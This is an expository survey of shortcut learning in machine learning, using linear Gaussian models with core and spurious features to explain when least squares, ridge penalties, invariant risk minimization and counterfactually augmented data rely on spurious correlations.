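# Linear models with core and spurious features as a toy model of shortcut learning

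## Shortcut learning and the linear model used to study it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained models to rely on inputs that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The label is whatever the model has to predict, such as a species, a diagnosis or a price. Older names for much the same thing include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner for cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups these under one name and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fails on examples of a systematically different kind.

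The Waterbirds dataset gives a concrete example of shortcut learning. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The test images split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare combinations are common enough to measure. After ordinary training, ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3%, weighted to the training mix, but was only 60.0%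 in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

That gap would do little harm if the network were only used on photographs with the same mix of backgrounds as the training data, but the shortcut causes errors when the data change. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Testing it on more scans from the same hospitals could not have revealed the problem.

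Shortcut learning still has no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, identify three definitions of a shortcut in use. It can be defined as a feature that gives high accuracy until the data distribution changes, one whose correlation with the label is not causal, or one that small adversarial changes to the input can corrupt. These definitions can classify different features as shortcuts. The linear model fits the first definition, which Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) recently formalized in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning occurs when the predictor relies on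 the spurious part.

The basic linear model is stricter, because its spurious part adds no information beyond the core part even in training. Strictly, that part would not count as spurious under the definition above. A trained model that relies on such a feature does worse than it could on its own training distribution, which makes the behaviour more puzzling but also easier to isolate.

### Some statistics

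Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Training means choosing the weights. The squared loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, averaged over examples, and least squares chooses the weights that minimize this average on the training data.

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariances for a list of inputs form a square matrix Σ, called the covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal.

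The multivariate Gaussian extends the bell curve to several variables. Their means and covariance matrix determine it completely. If variables are jointly Gaussian and some are known, the expected value of any other is a linear function of the known ones. Much of what follows relies on this property.

A distribution shift is a difference between training and test data. The shift here is mostly a change in the correlation between the spurious features and the label, as when waterbirds start appearing in forests.

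### The basic model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, state the model in a simple form. An input X has m coordinates and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, written N(0, Σ). The coordinates fall into a core set and a spurious set, marked below by the subscripts c and s. The label is

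Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W,

where ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the sum of the coordinates of X weighted by the entries of θ*, and W is Gaussian noise independent of X. The vector θ* is zero on every spurious coordinate. The label therefore depends on the input only through the core features, and once these are known the spurious ones say nothing more about it. They can still correlate with the label, because Σ can have non-zero entries that link them to the core features. Data of this kind have core-determined labels.

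The smallest version has one core coordinate X_c and one spurious coordinate X_s, each with variance 1, and a correlation ρ between them, with ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The label is Y = X_c + W, and W has variance σ². A linear model predicts w_c X_c + w_s X_s. Its expected squared loss is

(1 − w_c)² + w_s² − 2ρ(1 − w_c)w_s + σ²,

which one can rearrange into

(1 − w_c − ρw_s)² + (1 − ρ²)w_s² + σ².

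The final σ² is noise that no predictor can remove. The rest of the expression is zero only when w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, so the best predictor ignores the spurious coordinate. The same holds for any number of coordinates and any invertible Σ. With unlimited data, least squares gives the weights Σ⁻¹E[XY], which equal θ* because E[XY] = Σθ*.

The rearranged formula also shows that a spurious weight w_s raises the training loss by at least (1 − ρ²)w_s², and by exactly that amount if the core weight adjusts to compensate. The factor 1 − ρ² is the variance that remains in the spurious coordinate once the core one is known, and it equals 0.19 at ρ = 0.9. The closer the two coordinates are to identical, the less the training loss rises when the model uses the spurious one, so a fairly weak influence from elsewhere can be enough to move the weights.

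### Why a linear model, and what it leaves out

The linear model is useful mainly because the researcher chooses the correct weights, θ*, before training starts. The correct weight on the spurious feature is zero, so the trained weight on that feature shows how much the model relies on it. For an image network, nobody can say how much it should use a bird's outline compared with its beak.

The solutions also have closed forms. Stack n training inputs as the rows of a matrix Z and their labels in a vector G. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, write the least-squares weights as (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀG, provided the inverse exists. With a ridge penalty of strength λ on the sum of squared weights, the weights become (ZᵀZ + nλI)⁻¹ZᵀG, where I is the identity matrix. One can then use algebra to work out the effect of a stronger penalty or a stronger correlation,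 and check the result by simulation.

Under squared loss, the best possible predictor is the expected value of the label given the input. Because the variables are assumed to be jointly Gaussian, this expected value is a linear function of the input, so no network, however large, can outperform the best linear model on these data. If a linear model uses the spurious feature, this is not because linear models are too simple for the task.

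The linear model omits much of what happens when a network learns from images. Its core and spurious features sit in separate coordinates, whereas the same pixel can show the bird in one photograph and the background in another. The features are also given, while a network has to construct them from raw input, and a texture may be far easier to construct than a shape. The model has no layers, so nothing in it corresponds to learning a representation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, acknowledge a similar limitation of their Gaussian data, in which two noise variances determine how hard each attribute is to estimate. In real images, the label may be a more complicated function of the input than the spurious attribute is, and training may favour the simpler function for that reason alone.

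The linear model also addresses a narrower question than the general one about shortcuts, namely why a model would use the spurious feature when enough data always favour the core one. Limited data, a penalty on the weights, or training on deliberately perturbed inputs could be responsible. Shortcuts can also arise when the training data do not favour the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape and position both predicted the label perfectly, so nothing in the training data could favour shape. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

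### Measures of reliance

Reliance is how much a model's output depends on the spurious features, and studies measure it differently. The simplest measure is the spurious weight itself, w_s in the two-coordinate version. With many coordinates, Moayeri and colleagues divide the sum of the squared spurious weights by the sum of all the squared weights. This share ranges from 0, for a model that uses only core features, to 1, for a model that uses only spurious ones.

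Bombari and Mondelli look at the model's outputs instead. Suppose we replace the boat in a picture of a boat on blue water with a truck and keep the water. If the model's output still leans towards "boat", the background must be responsible. Their spurious covariance, C, formalizes this as the covariance between the true label and the model's output after the core features are replaced with an independent draw. In the two-coordinate version, C = ρw_s.

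A more direct test is to change the correlation and measure the loss again. Moayeri and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the part of the matrix that generates the spurious coordinates. They then compared a model trained on all the features with one trained on the core features alone. In the two-coordinate version, changing the correlation from ρ to ρ′ changes the loss by 2(ρ − ρ′)(1 − w_c)w_s. The loss therefore changes only if the spurious weight is nonzero and the core weight differs from 1. If w_c = 1, the loss is w_s² both before and after the shift.

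The table gives these measures for some predictors trained at ρ = 0.9. The losses are reported after subtracting σ², and a predictor that always outputs zero would have a loss of 1.

| Weights (w_c, w_s) | Share of squared weight on X_s | C | Loss at ρ = 0.9 | Loss at ρ = 0 | Loss at ρ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
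| (0.5, 0.05), with X_s multiplied by 10 | 1% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| (0, 0.9) | 100% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 3.43 |

The two middle rows describe the same predictor. Multiplying the spurious coordinate by ten, as a change of units would, allows a weight one-tenth the size to produce identical outputs, and the share of squared weight drops from 50% to about 1%. Measures built on weights are therefore comparable only between models whose features have the same scale. The spurious covariance and the losses do not have this defect. (Rescaling a feature before training is another matter, since it can change which predictor the training arrives at.)

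The spurious covariance C also gives a lower bound on the loss after a shift in which core and spurious features are drawn independently. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the model's output on these recombined inputs and the noise-free label both have mean zero and mean square one, the squared loss on these inputs is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.6, the bound is 0.4.

Classification has its own measure, worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among groups defined by label and spurious attribute. It is 40% for the Waterbirds network above. This measure is close to what users would care about, but it can also depend on factors other than reliance, such as one group having more wrong labels than another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points to a known error in Waterbirds, where three species labelled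 as waterbirds are really landbirds, and attributes an odd pattern in its worst-group results to that error.

### Where the model and its terms come from

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) uses the word "core" in this sense. In that paper, core features keep roughly the same distribution within each class wherever the data come from, while the distribution of "style" features, such as image brightness or a person's posture, can change. The distinction comes from Gong et al. (2016).

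In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) distinguish "invariant" from "spurious" correlations. They call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They propose finding the invariant correlations by comparing "environments", which are batches of data collected under different circumstances, and they use a linear Gaussian model with three variables, one of them the label, to show how standard training methods fail to find them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) uses the same two terms in its analysis of linear classifiers, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) still tests its method on a linear Gaussian model from Arjovsky and colleagues.

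*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) keeps the term "invariant" but deliberately replaces "spurious" with "environmental". In its model, the label comes first and generates both kinds of feature, and the paper points out that a correlation is not strictly spurious if it exists because the label causes the feature. This seems right, but "spurious" has remained the usual term. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous, though it notes a difference in emphasis. "Spurious" often suggests an accident of a badly made dataset, while "shortcut" suggests a feature that a model easily comes to rely on.

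The 2020 classification paper by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues already uses "core" and "spurious" for separate blocks of Gaussian coordinates. For regression, Khani and Liang (2020) use a close forerunner of the basic model in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In their version, the target and the spurious feature are both noiseless linear functions of the core features, so the spurious feature again adds no information. Moayeri and colleagues allow noise in the label and a general covariance matrix, and Bombari and Mondelli work with the same structure in high dimensions.

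Researchers still use such models alongside theory for neural networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), which uses "signal" for what others call "core", studies a problem that no linear model can solve, but acknowledges that theory about spurious correlations is useful even for linear models. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) applies the idea to preference optimization, the training of models on comparisons between alternative responses. Each response has a Gaussian core vector and a Gaussian spurious vector, and in the simpler experiments the model that scores responses is linear in the two. One parameter lets the spurious vector track the quality of the response directly, and another lets it correlate with the core vector through shared noise. The distinction matters because a spurious feature that tracks the label directly, even noisily, can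 improve even the best predictor.

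## When the best linear predictor uses the spurious feature

With unlimited training data and no penalty, least squares puts weight on the spurious feature only if the best linear predictor does. Any such weight therefore comes from how the core features, the spurious feature and the label are generated, not from a small or unlucky sample.

### Why the weight is zero in the basic model

In the basic model, the best weights are θ*, which is zero on every spurious coordinate. With these weights, the only error is the noise W. Since W has zero covariance with every input, changing the weights cannot reduce the loss.

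This argument uses only covariances, so it does not need Gaussian data. The spurious feature gets zero weight regardless of the strength of the correlation, whether it is 0.1 or 0.99. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same result in a causal version of the model, where a hidden common cause drives both features but only the core feature affects the label.

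The model therefore relies on the spurious feature only when there is a further cause, such as a ridge penalty. Two other causes work without a penalty because they change which predictor is best.

### Noise in the core feature

Suppose the model sees only an imperfect measurement of the core feature, X_c + N, where the noise N has variance ν and is independent of everything else. In the two-coordinate version, the variance of the first input rises from 1 to 1 + ν, while its covariance with the spurious coordinate stays at ρ. The covariances with the label are still 1 and ρ. Solving the two least-squares equations gives

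w_c = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ν − ρ²),  w_s = ρν/(1 + ν − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.8 and ν = 0.5, the core feature gets a weight of 0.42 and the spurious feature gets 0.47, even though the spurious feature has no effect on the label. The spurious feature acts as a second noisy reading of X_c, and the two readings together predict the label better than either does alone.

The table shows how this changes the loss at several noise levels, with weights trained at ρ = 0.8. The losses again leave out σ², so always predicting zero would give a loss of 1.

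| ν | w_c | w_s | Loss at ρ = 0.8 | Loss at ρ = −0.8 | Loss using only the noisy core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 2.14 | 0.67 |

If the correlation is strong, even a little noise shifts much of the weight to the spurious feature. At ρ = 0.99, noise with 2% of the core feature's variance splits the weight almost equally between the two features. As ν goes to infinity, the core weight falls to zero and the spurious weight approaches ρ. Omitting the core feature from the data has the same effect. For instance, a diagnostic model without access to smoking history would put weight on anything in the record that correlates with smoking.

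Noise on the spurious feature lowers its weight, but only if the core feature is noisy too. With noise of variance 0.5 on both features and ρ = 0.8, the weights are 0.53 on the core feature and 0.25 on the spurious one. If the core feature has no noise, the spurious weight is zero however noisy the spurious feature is.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deep networks, because a network that learns from limited data represents the core features imperfectly. They call their analysis speculative, but they draw a testable prediction from it. Noise on the words that determine the label should lower accuracy most on new kinds of data, while noise on the other words should lower it least there. They tested this on a linear classifier trained on film reviews, which was 87.8% accurate on other film reviews and 79.9% accurate on Yelp reviews. Replacing the words that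 people had marked as decisive lowered accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. Replacing the remaining words lowered it by about 10% on film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. The prediction held only in a weaker, relative form for BERT, a pretrained language model, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Noise on the unmarked words lowered BERT's accuracy everywhere, but by less on new datasets (2.3% to 5.5%) than on the original one (6.2%).

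### A spurious feature that comes from the label

The second cause is a spurious feature that carries information about the label that the core features lack. This happens with label-generated features, where the label comes first and the features are noisy signals of it. In the simplest example, from Arjovsky and colleagues, only the spurious feature arises this way:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²,  X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

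The core feature X₁ and the spurious feature X₂ estimate Y with error variances of σ² and 1, respectively. The best linear predictor weights each feature in inverse proportion to its error variance, so the weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂.

If σ² = 1 and X₁ has variance 1, both weights are one half. The expected squared error is then 0.5, compared with 1 for the best predictor that uses the core feature alone. If the sign later flips, so that X₂ = −Y + noise, the error rises to 3.5, which is worse than the error of 2 from always predicting zero.

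The spurious feature X₂ gets weight here because it carries some information about the label's noise, which X₁ cannot predict. Measuring X₁ better would not change this, since the model already receives its exact value. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, call such a feature "endogenously" spurious because it correlates with the label's noise. An "exogenously" spurious feature, like the one in the basic model, is uncorrelated with that noise, and including it by mistake only makes the estimates slightly less precise.

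If the label generates both the core and the spurious features, each kind is a separate noisy signal of the label, and the best predictor combines them. Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the two kinds then play similar roles in producing the training data, so they cannot be distinguished from that data alone. Any remedy needs outside information about what will change.

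### Whether to call such a feature spurious

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski avoided the word "spurious" for features that the label causes, which is consistent with standard statistical usage. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) define the statistical sense of the term as a non-causal relationship that arises by coincidence or through a third variable. The spurious feature in the basic model can fit this definition, but X₂ above does not.

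Machine learning researchers rarely use "spurious" in its strict statistical sense. In a first round of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead called correlations spurious when they were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused social harm. These standards can conflict with the statistical one. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night correlate because both depend on the phase of the moon. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense but stable enough to be useful.

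The same dispute arises in text classification. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts the word "Titanic", which may correlate with positive reviews only because the film is famous, with the word "not", which affects what a sentence means. Both words can mislead a model, but a model that ignored "not" would lose information that even a person needs to judge the sentiment.

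The terminology matters less than how much removing the feature raises the error. Removing it doesn't raise the error in the basic model, but in the example with σ² = 1 it doubles the error as long as the training correlation holds. If X₂ = kY + noise at test time, with k = 1 in training, the predictor that uses both features has the lower error as long as k is between about 0.38 and 2.62. Removing the feature therefore helps only if k changes a lot. Gu and colleagues make the same point about telling cows from camels. If 95% of the animals appear on their usual background in one training set and 70% in another, ignoring the background is best when the usual pairing disappears completely, but will probably lower accuracy wherever the pairing holds more than half the time.

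### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues get the missing information by comparing environments. Suppose the example above has two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and that X₁ has variance σ² in each. Least squares on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments, while least squares on X₂ alone gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so the relationship between X₂ and the target is not stable.

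Pooling the environments discards that evidence and gives weights of about 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) makes the same point about a wider class of models. Minimizing the error in the worst environment doesn't help either, because Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' errors, and every such average favours X₂ here.

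Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation, which transforms the input, and a final predictor that uses the result. Training minimizes the total loss over all environments, but only among representations for which a single final predictor is optimal in every environment. This is hard to compute, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final predictor as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty for any environment in which a slightly different multiplier would lower the loss.

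The linear example shows how the constraint works. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, no change of multiplier lowers the loss if

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

With one environment, the equation has a curve of solutions, including the ordinary least-squares weights. With two different values of σ², it can hold in both environments only if the bracket and b² are each zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 1 or 0. Setting a = 0 makes every prediction zero and gives a higher training loss, so the IRM solution is a = 1, b = 0, which ignores X₂. This predictor works for any σ², including values far outside the training range.

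Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on simulated data with ten core and ten spurious features, hidden common causes and three environments. It recovered the weights more accurately than ordinary training in every variant, usually by orders of magnitude. Their example is still used, for instance in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which presents it as a case where minimizing training error leads away from the true relationship.

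### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that such success depends on having few spurious dimensions. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and the features are

z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c²I),  z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e²I).

The core features z_c behave the same way in every environment e, but the mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the spurious features z_e depend on e. The model takes a linear mixture of the core and spurious features as input and has unlimited data from each environment.

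Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of spurious dimensions. If E > d_e, then apart from degenerate cases, every non-trivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint uses no spurious features. If E ≤ d_e and the spurious means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on core features alone. IRM minimizes training loss among the solutions that satisfy the constraint, so it will not select the core-only predictor in this case.

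The proof constructs a combination of spurious features that looks stable in the training environments. Suppose there are two environments and two spurious features, all with variance 1. For y = 1, the features have means (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. Each feature's relationship to the label changes, but their sum has mean 3 in both environments, so the same weight on the sum is optimal in both. In a third environment with means (−1, −2), the sum would have mean −3 and that weight would be wrong, but the training data do not include such an environment. In general, with E environments and d_e spurious features, the combination must satisfy E linear equations in d_e unknowns, which have a solution when E ≤ d_e.

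Even a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have lower error than the core-only predictor in every training environment where the combined spurious signal is strong enough. Image data probably has far more spurious dimensions than environments.

If the observations are a nonlinear mixture of the features, more environments may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is exponentially small in d_e, so the problem would hardly show up in training. On a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinary model, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets nearly every example wrong. The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient-based training of a real network would find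 it.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can fail with just one spurious feature. In their example, the label and both features take the values 1 and −1. The core feature X₁ matches the label 90% of the time, and the spurious feature X₂ matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The predictor 0.625X₁ + 0.33X₂ passes the multiplier test however often X₂ matches the label, because the terms that depend on the environment cancel, so adding more environments of this kind cannot rule it out. When X₂ matches the label only 10% of the time, its loss (half the squared error) is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor. All three predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers, so in this example the failure affects only the model's confidence.

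The training environments can also be too similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that the IRMv1 penalty can then stay small for a representation built on spurious features, even if it would be large in the test environment. The weights of 0.952 and 0.976 above differ by less than 3%.

### Repairs to invariance methods

Later work showed that the need for one environment per spurious dimension is a limitation of IRM and related methods, and that data from far fewer environments can contain enough information. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses the same Gaussian model but compares covariance matrices. Among examples with the same label, the covariance is the sum of a core part, which is the same in every environment, and a spurious part proportional to σ_e². Subtracting one environment's matrix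 from another's cancels the core part, and the remainder identifies the spurious directions. Two environments are enough if their values of σ_e² differ. Applying the paper's methods to features from trained networks consistently improved worst-case accuracy.

This shortcut depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) lets the spurious covariance vary more generally, with a random component in each environment. Its algorithm takes a fresh batch of environments in each round and keeps only the directions whose covariance, given the label, matches across the batch. This preserves the core directions, which always match, and soon removes the spurious ones. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions. Under the same assumptions, ordinary training and IRM can still fail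 unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

A different problem arises when the distribution of core features changes between environments. Risk extrapolation (REx), an alternative to IRM, penalizes differences in average loss between environments. If one hospital sees harder cases than another, even the right predictor has a higher loss at that hospital, and REx penalizes it. To correct for this, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, weight each example by how common its core features are in the other environment, so that the two averages cover the same mix of cases. For linear regression with label-generated spurious features, they prove that if the weighted losses are equal, the coefficients on the spurious features must be zero. The proof still requires more environments than spurious dimensions and a condition that rules out degenerate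 cases.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on a variant of Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label better than shape does during training, but the colour correlation reverses at test time. In their hardest version, where the mix of digits also changed, the method's accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 61.3% for IRM, 58.2% for REx and 51.1% for ordinary training. On five more realistic image datasets, it averaged 62.5%, barely above the 62.0% for ordinary training. The method has to estimate how common the core features are without knowing which features are core, and its estimation procedure is not guaranteed to converge. Wong and colleagues also selected models using validation data from the test environment, which a real user would often not have.

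Gu and colleagues prove that even with two environments and exact covariance matrices, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero least-squares weights in both. They instead propose pooled least squares with a penalty on each feature based on how much including it could make predictions vary between environments. A stronger penalty moves the solution from the most predictive weights towards the invariant ones, so the user can choose how much accuracy to give up for protection against a shift. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) takes a probabilistic approach, again with a Gaussian linear model whose spurious features depend on the label.

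Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In their linear Gaussian model, γ measures this diversity as how much the spurious features' relation to the core features varies between environments. If the label's effect on the spurious features is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core features. If the effect varies along every spurious direction, the required sample size is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%.

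The evidence from real images is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues report that IRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% in a "low diversity" setting to 86% in a "high diversity" setting. But the second setting also removed the spurious bias that the environments shared, and ordinary training improved even more, from 68% to 84%. Most of IRM's gain therefore probably came from a weaker shortcut. Researchers who control the data can deliberately vary the strength of the spurious correlation across training environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does to test IRM on text classification.

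### Counterfactually augmented data

Another remedy, counterfactually augmented data, does not require environments. People edit each example just enough to change its label, and the model trains on both versions. For example, they might turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one that still uses the word "horror", so the word no longer predicts the sentiment.

Joshi and He analyse least squares trained on original and edited examples together, using the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues with a single training distribution. An ideal edit moves the core features from the mean of one class to the mean of the other and leaves the spurious features alone. Every value of the spurious features then appears once with each label. These features therefore have zero covariance with both the label and the core features, so their weights are zero. The editors don't have to identify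 the spurious features, as long as they change all the core ones.

If the editors change only some of the core features, the unedited ones also appear with both labels and get zero weight. To see the cost, suppose that all noise variances are 1 and that the core and spurious mean vectors each have length 1. Let m be the squared length of the edited part of the core mean, so that m = 1 when the edits are complete. On test data where the spurious features are pure noise, the expected squared error in predicting the label is

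- 1/2 after complete edits,
- 2/3 with no edits,
- 1/(1 + m) after partial edits.

Partial editing is therefore worse than no editing if m is below one half. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.767, but the assumptions they state seem to give one half. With either threshold, the augmentation can remove more useful information than harmful information.

They looked for this effect in RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted the human edits by type and trained on one type at a time, using the same number of examples throughout. After training on edits that only inserted words, accuracy was 79.3% on new examples of that type, 67.8% on examples where editors had replaced words, and 55.0% on examples where they had changed a negation. Training on ordinary data gave 75.2% on the replacement examples and 69.3% on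 the negation examples. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on a separate dataset, as the linear analysis would suggest.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the pattern was weaker. Training on word replacements worked better than training on the ordinary data for every other type of edit, while training on negations did slightly worse than the ordinary data on two of the other types. The linear model treats the core features as separate signals, so learning one doesn't help with another. A pretrained network may already represent several kinds of edit in similar ways, which could explain why training on one kind sometimes helped with the others. The linear analysis also assumes ideal edits, but the edits to SNLI strengthened existing spurious correlations of the label with negation words and with the overlap in wording between the two sentences.

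## Theory of regression with limited data

When the core features determine the labels and data is unlimited, least squares gives the spurious features no weight. Limited data alone only adds random error to the spurious weights. But training usually also keeps the weights small, either through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of the algorithm. This leads to systematic reliance on spurious features, because spreading weight across two correlated inputs can give similar predictions to using one, with a smaller sum of squared weights.

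### Least squares without a penalty

Bombari and Mondelli use the basic model with d core features, d spurious features and n training examples. They assume that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ, which are the variances of the data along its principal directions, stay between two positive constants as d grows. This rules out spurious features that are exact copies of core ones.

If n is at least 2d, the least-squares weights are

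θ̂ = θ* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε,

where Z again holds the training inputs and ε lists the label noise in the n examples. The first term ignores the spurious features. The second term is pure error, and it averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs. The spurious covariance C is therefore exactly zero on average over the noise, however strong the correlation between core and spurious features. In a single training set it is not exactly zero, but if n grows faster than d, then with high probability it is at most of order (log d)/√d.

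Even when the spurious weight is zero on average, it can be far from zero in a single fit. In the two-coordinate version, its standard deviation is about σ/√(n(1 − ρ²)). With n = 100 and σ = 1, that is 0.17 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.71 at ρ = 0.99. The weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so it would not count as a learned shortcut, but it still causes errors when the correlation changes.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem in linear probes, which are linear models trained to read some quantity from a neural network's internal activations. If a direction in the inputs has no true covariance with the target, the covariance measured in a finite sample will still differ slightly from zero. Least squares in effect divides this measured covariance by the variance along that direction, so the weight grows without limit as the variance shrinks. With a ridge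 penalty, which adds a constant to the divisor, the weight goes to zero instead.

In the two-coordinate version, the low-variance direction is the part of X_s that X_c does not explain, which has variance 1 − ρ². A large weight on this direction does little harm in training, where the data hardly vary along it, but the weight matters after a shift that makes X_s vary independently of X_c. A penalty reduces this random reliance on X_s but also introduces some systematic reliance on it.

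### How a ridge penalty creates reliance

The systematic effect is easiest to see with unlimited data. If the two-coordinate model minimizes the expected loss plus τ(w_c² + w_s²), the weights are

w_c = (1 + τ − ρ²)/((1 + τ)² − ρ²),  w_s = ρτ/((1 + τ)² − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, this gives weights of 0.53 on the core feature and 0.25 on the spurious one. These match the weights in the earlier example with noise of variance 0.5 on both features, because a ridge penalty and independent input noise both add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Even when the core feature is measured perfectly, a penalized model weights it as if it were noisy and uses the spurious feature as a second measurement of it.

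An L2 penalty on the weights can favor using the spurious feature. The correct weights (1, 0) have a sum of squares of 1, while the weights (0.5, 0.5) have a sum of squares of 0.5 and predict almost as well if the features are strongly correlated. Stopping gradient descent early shrinks the weights in a similar way.

The table shows the effect of different penalties at ρ = 0.8. The losses leave out σ².

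| τ | w_c | w_s | w_s/w_c | C | Loss at ρ = 0.8 | Loss at ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.094 | 0.464 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.113 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.332 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.742 | 0.937 |

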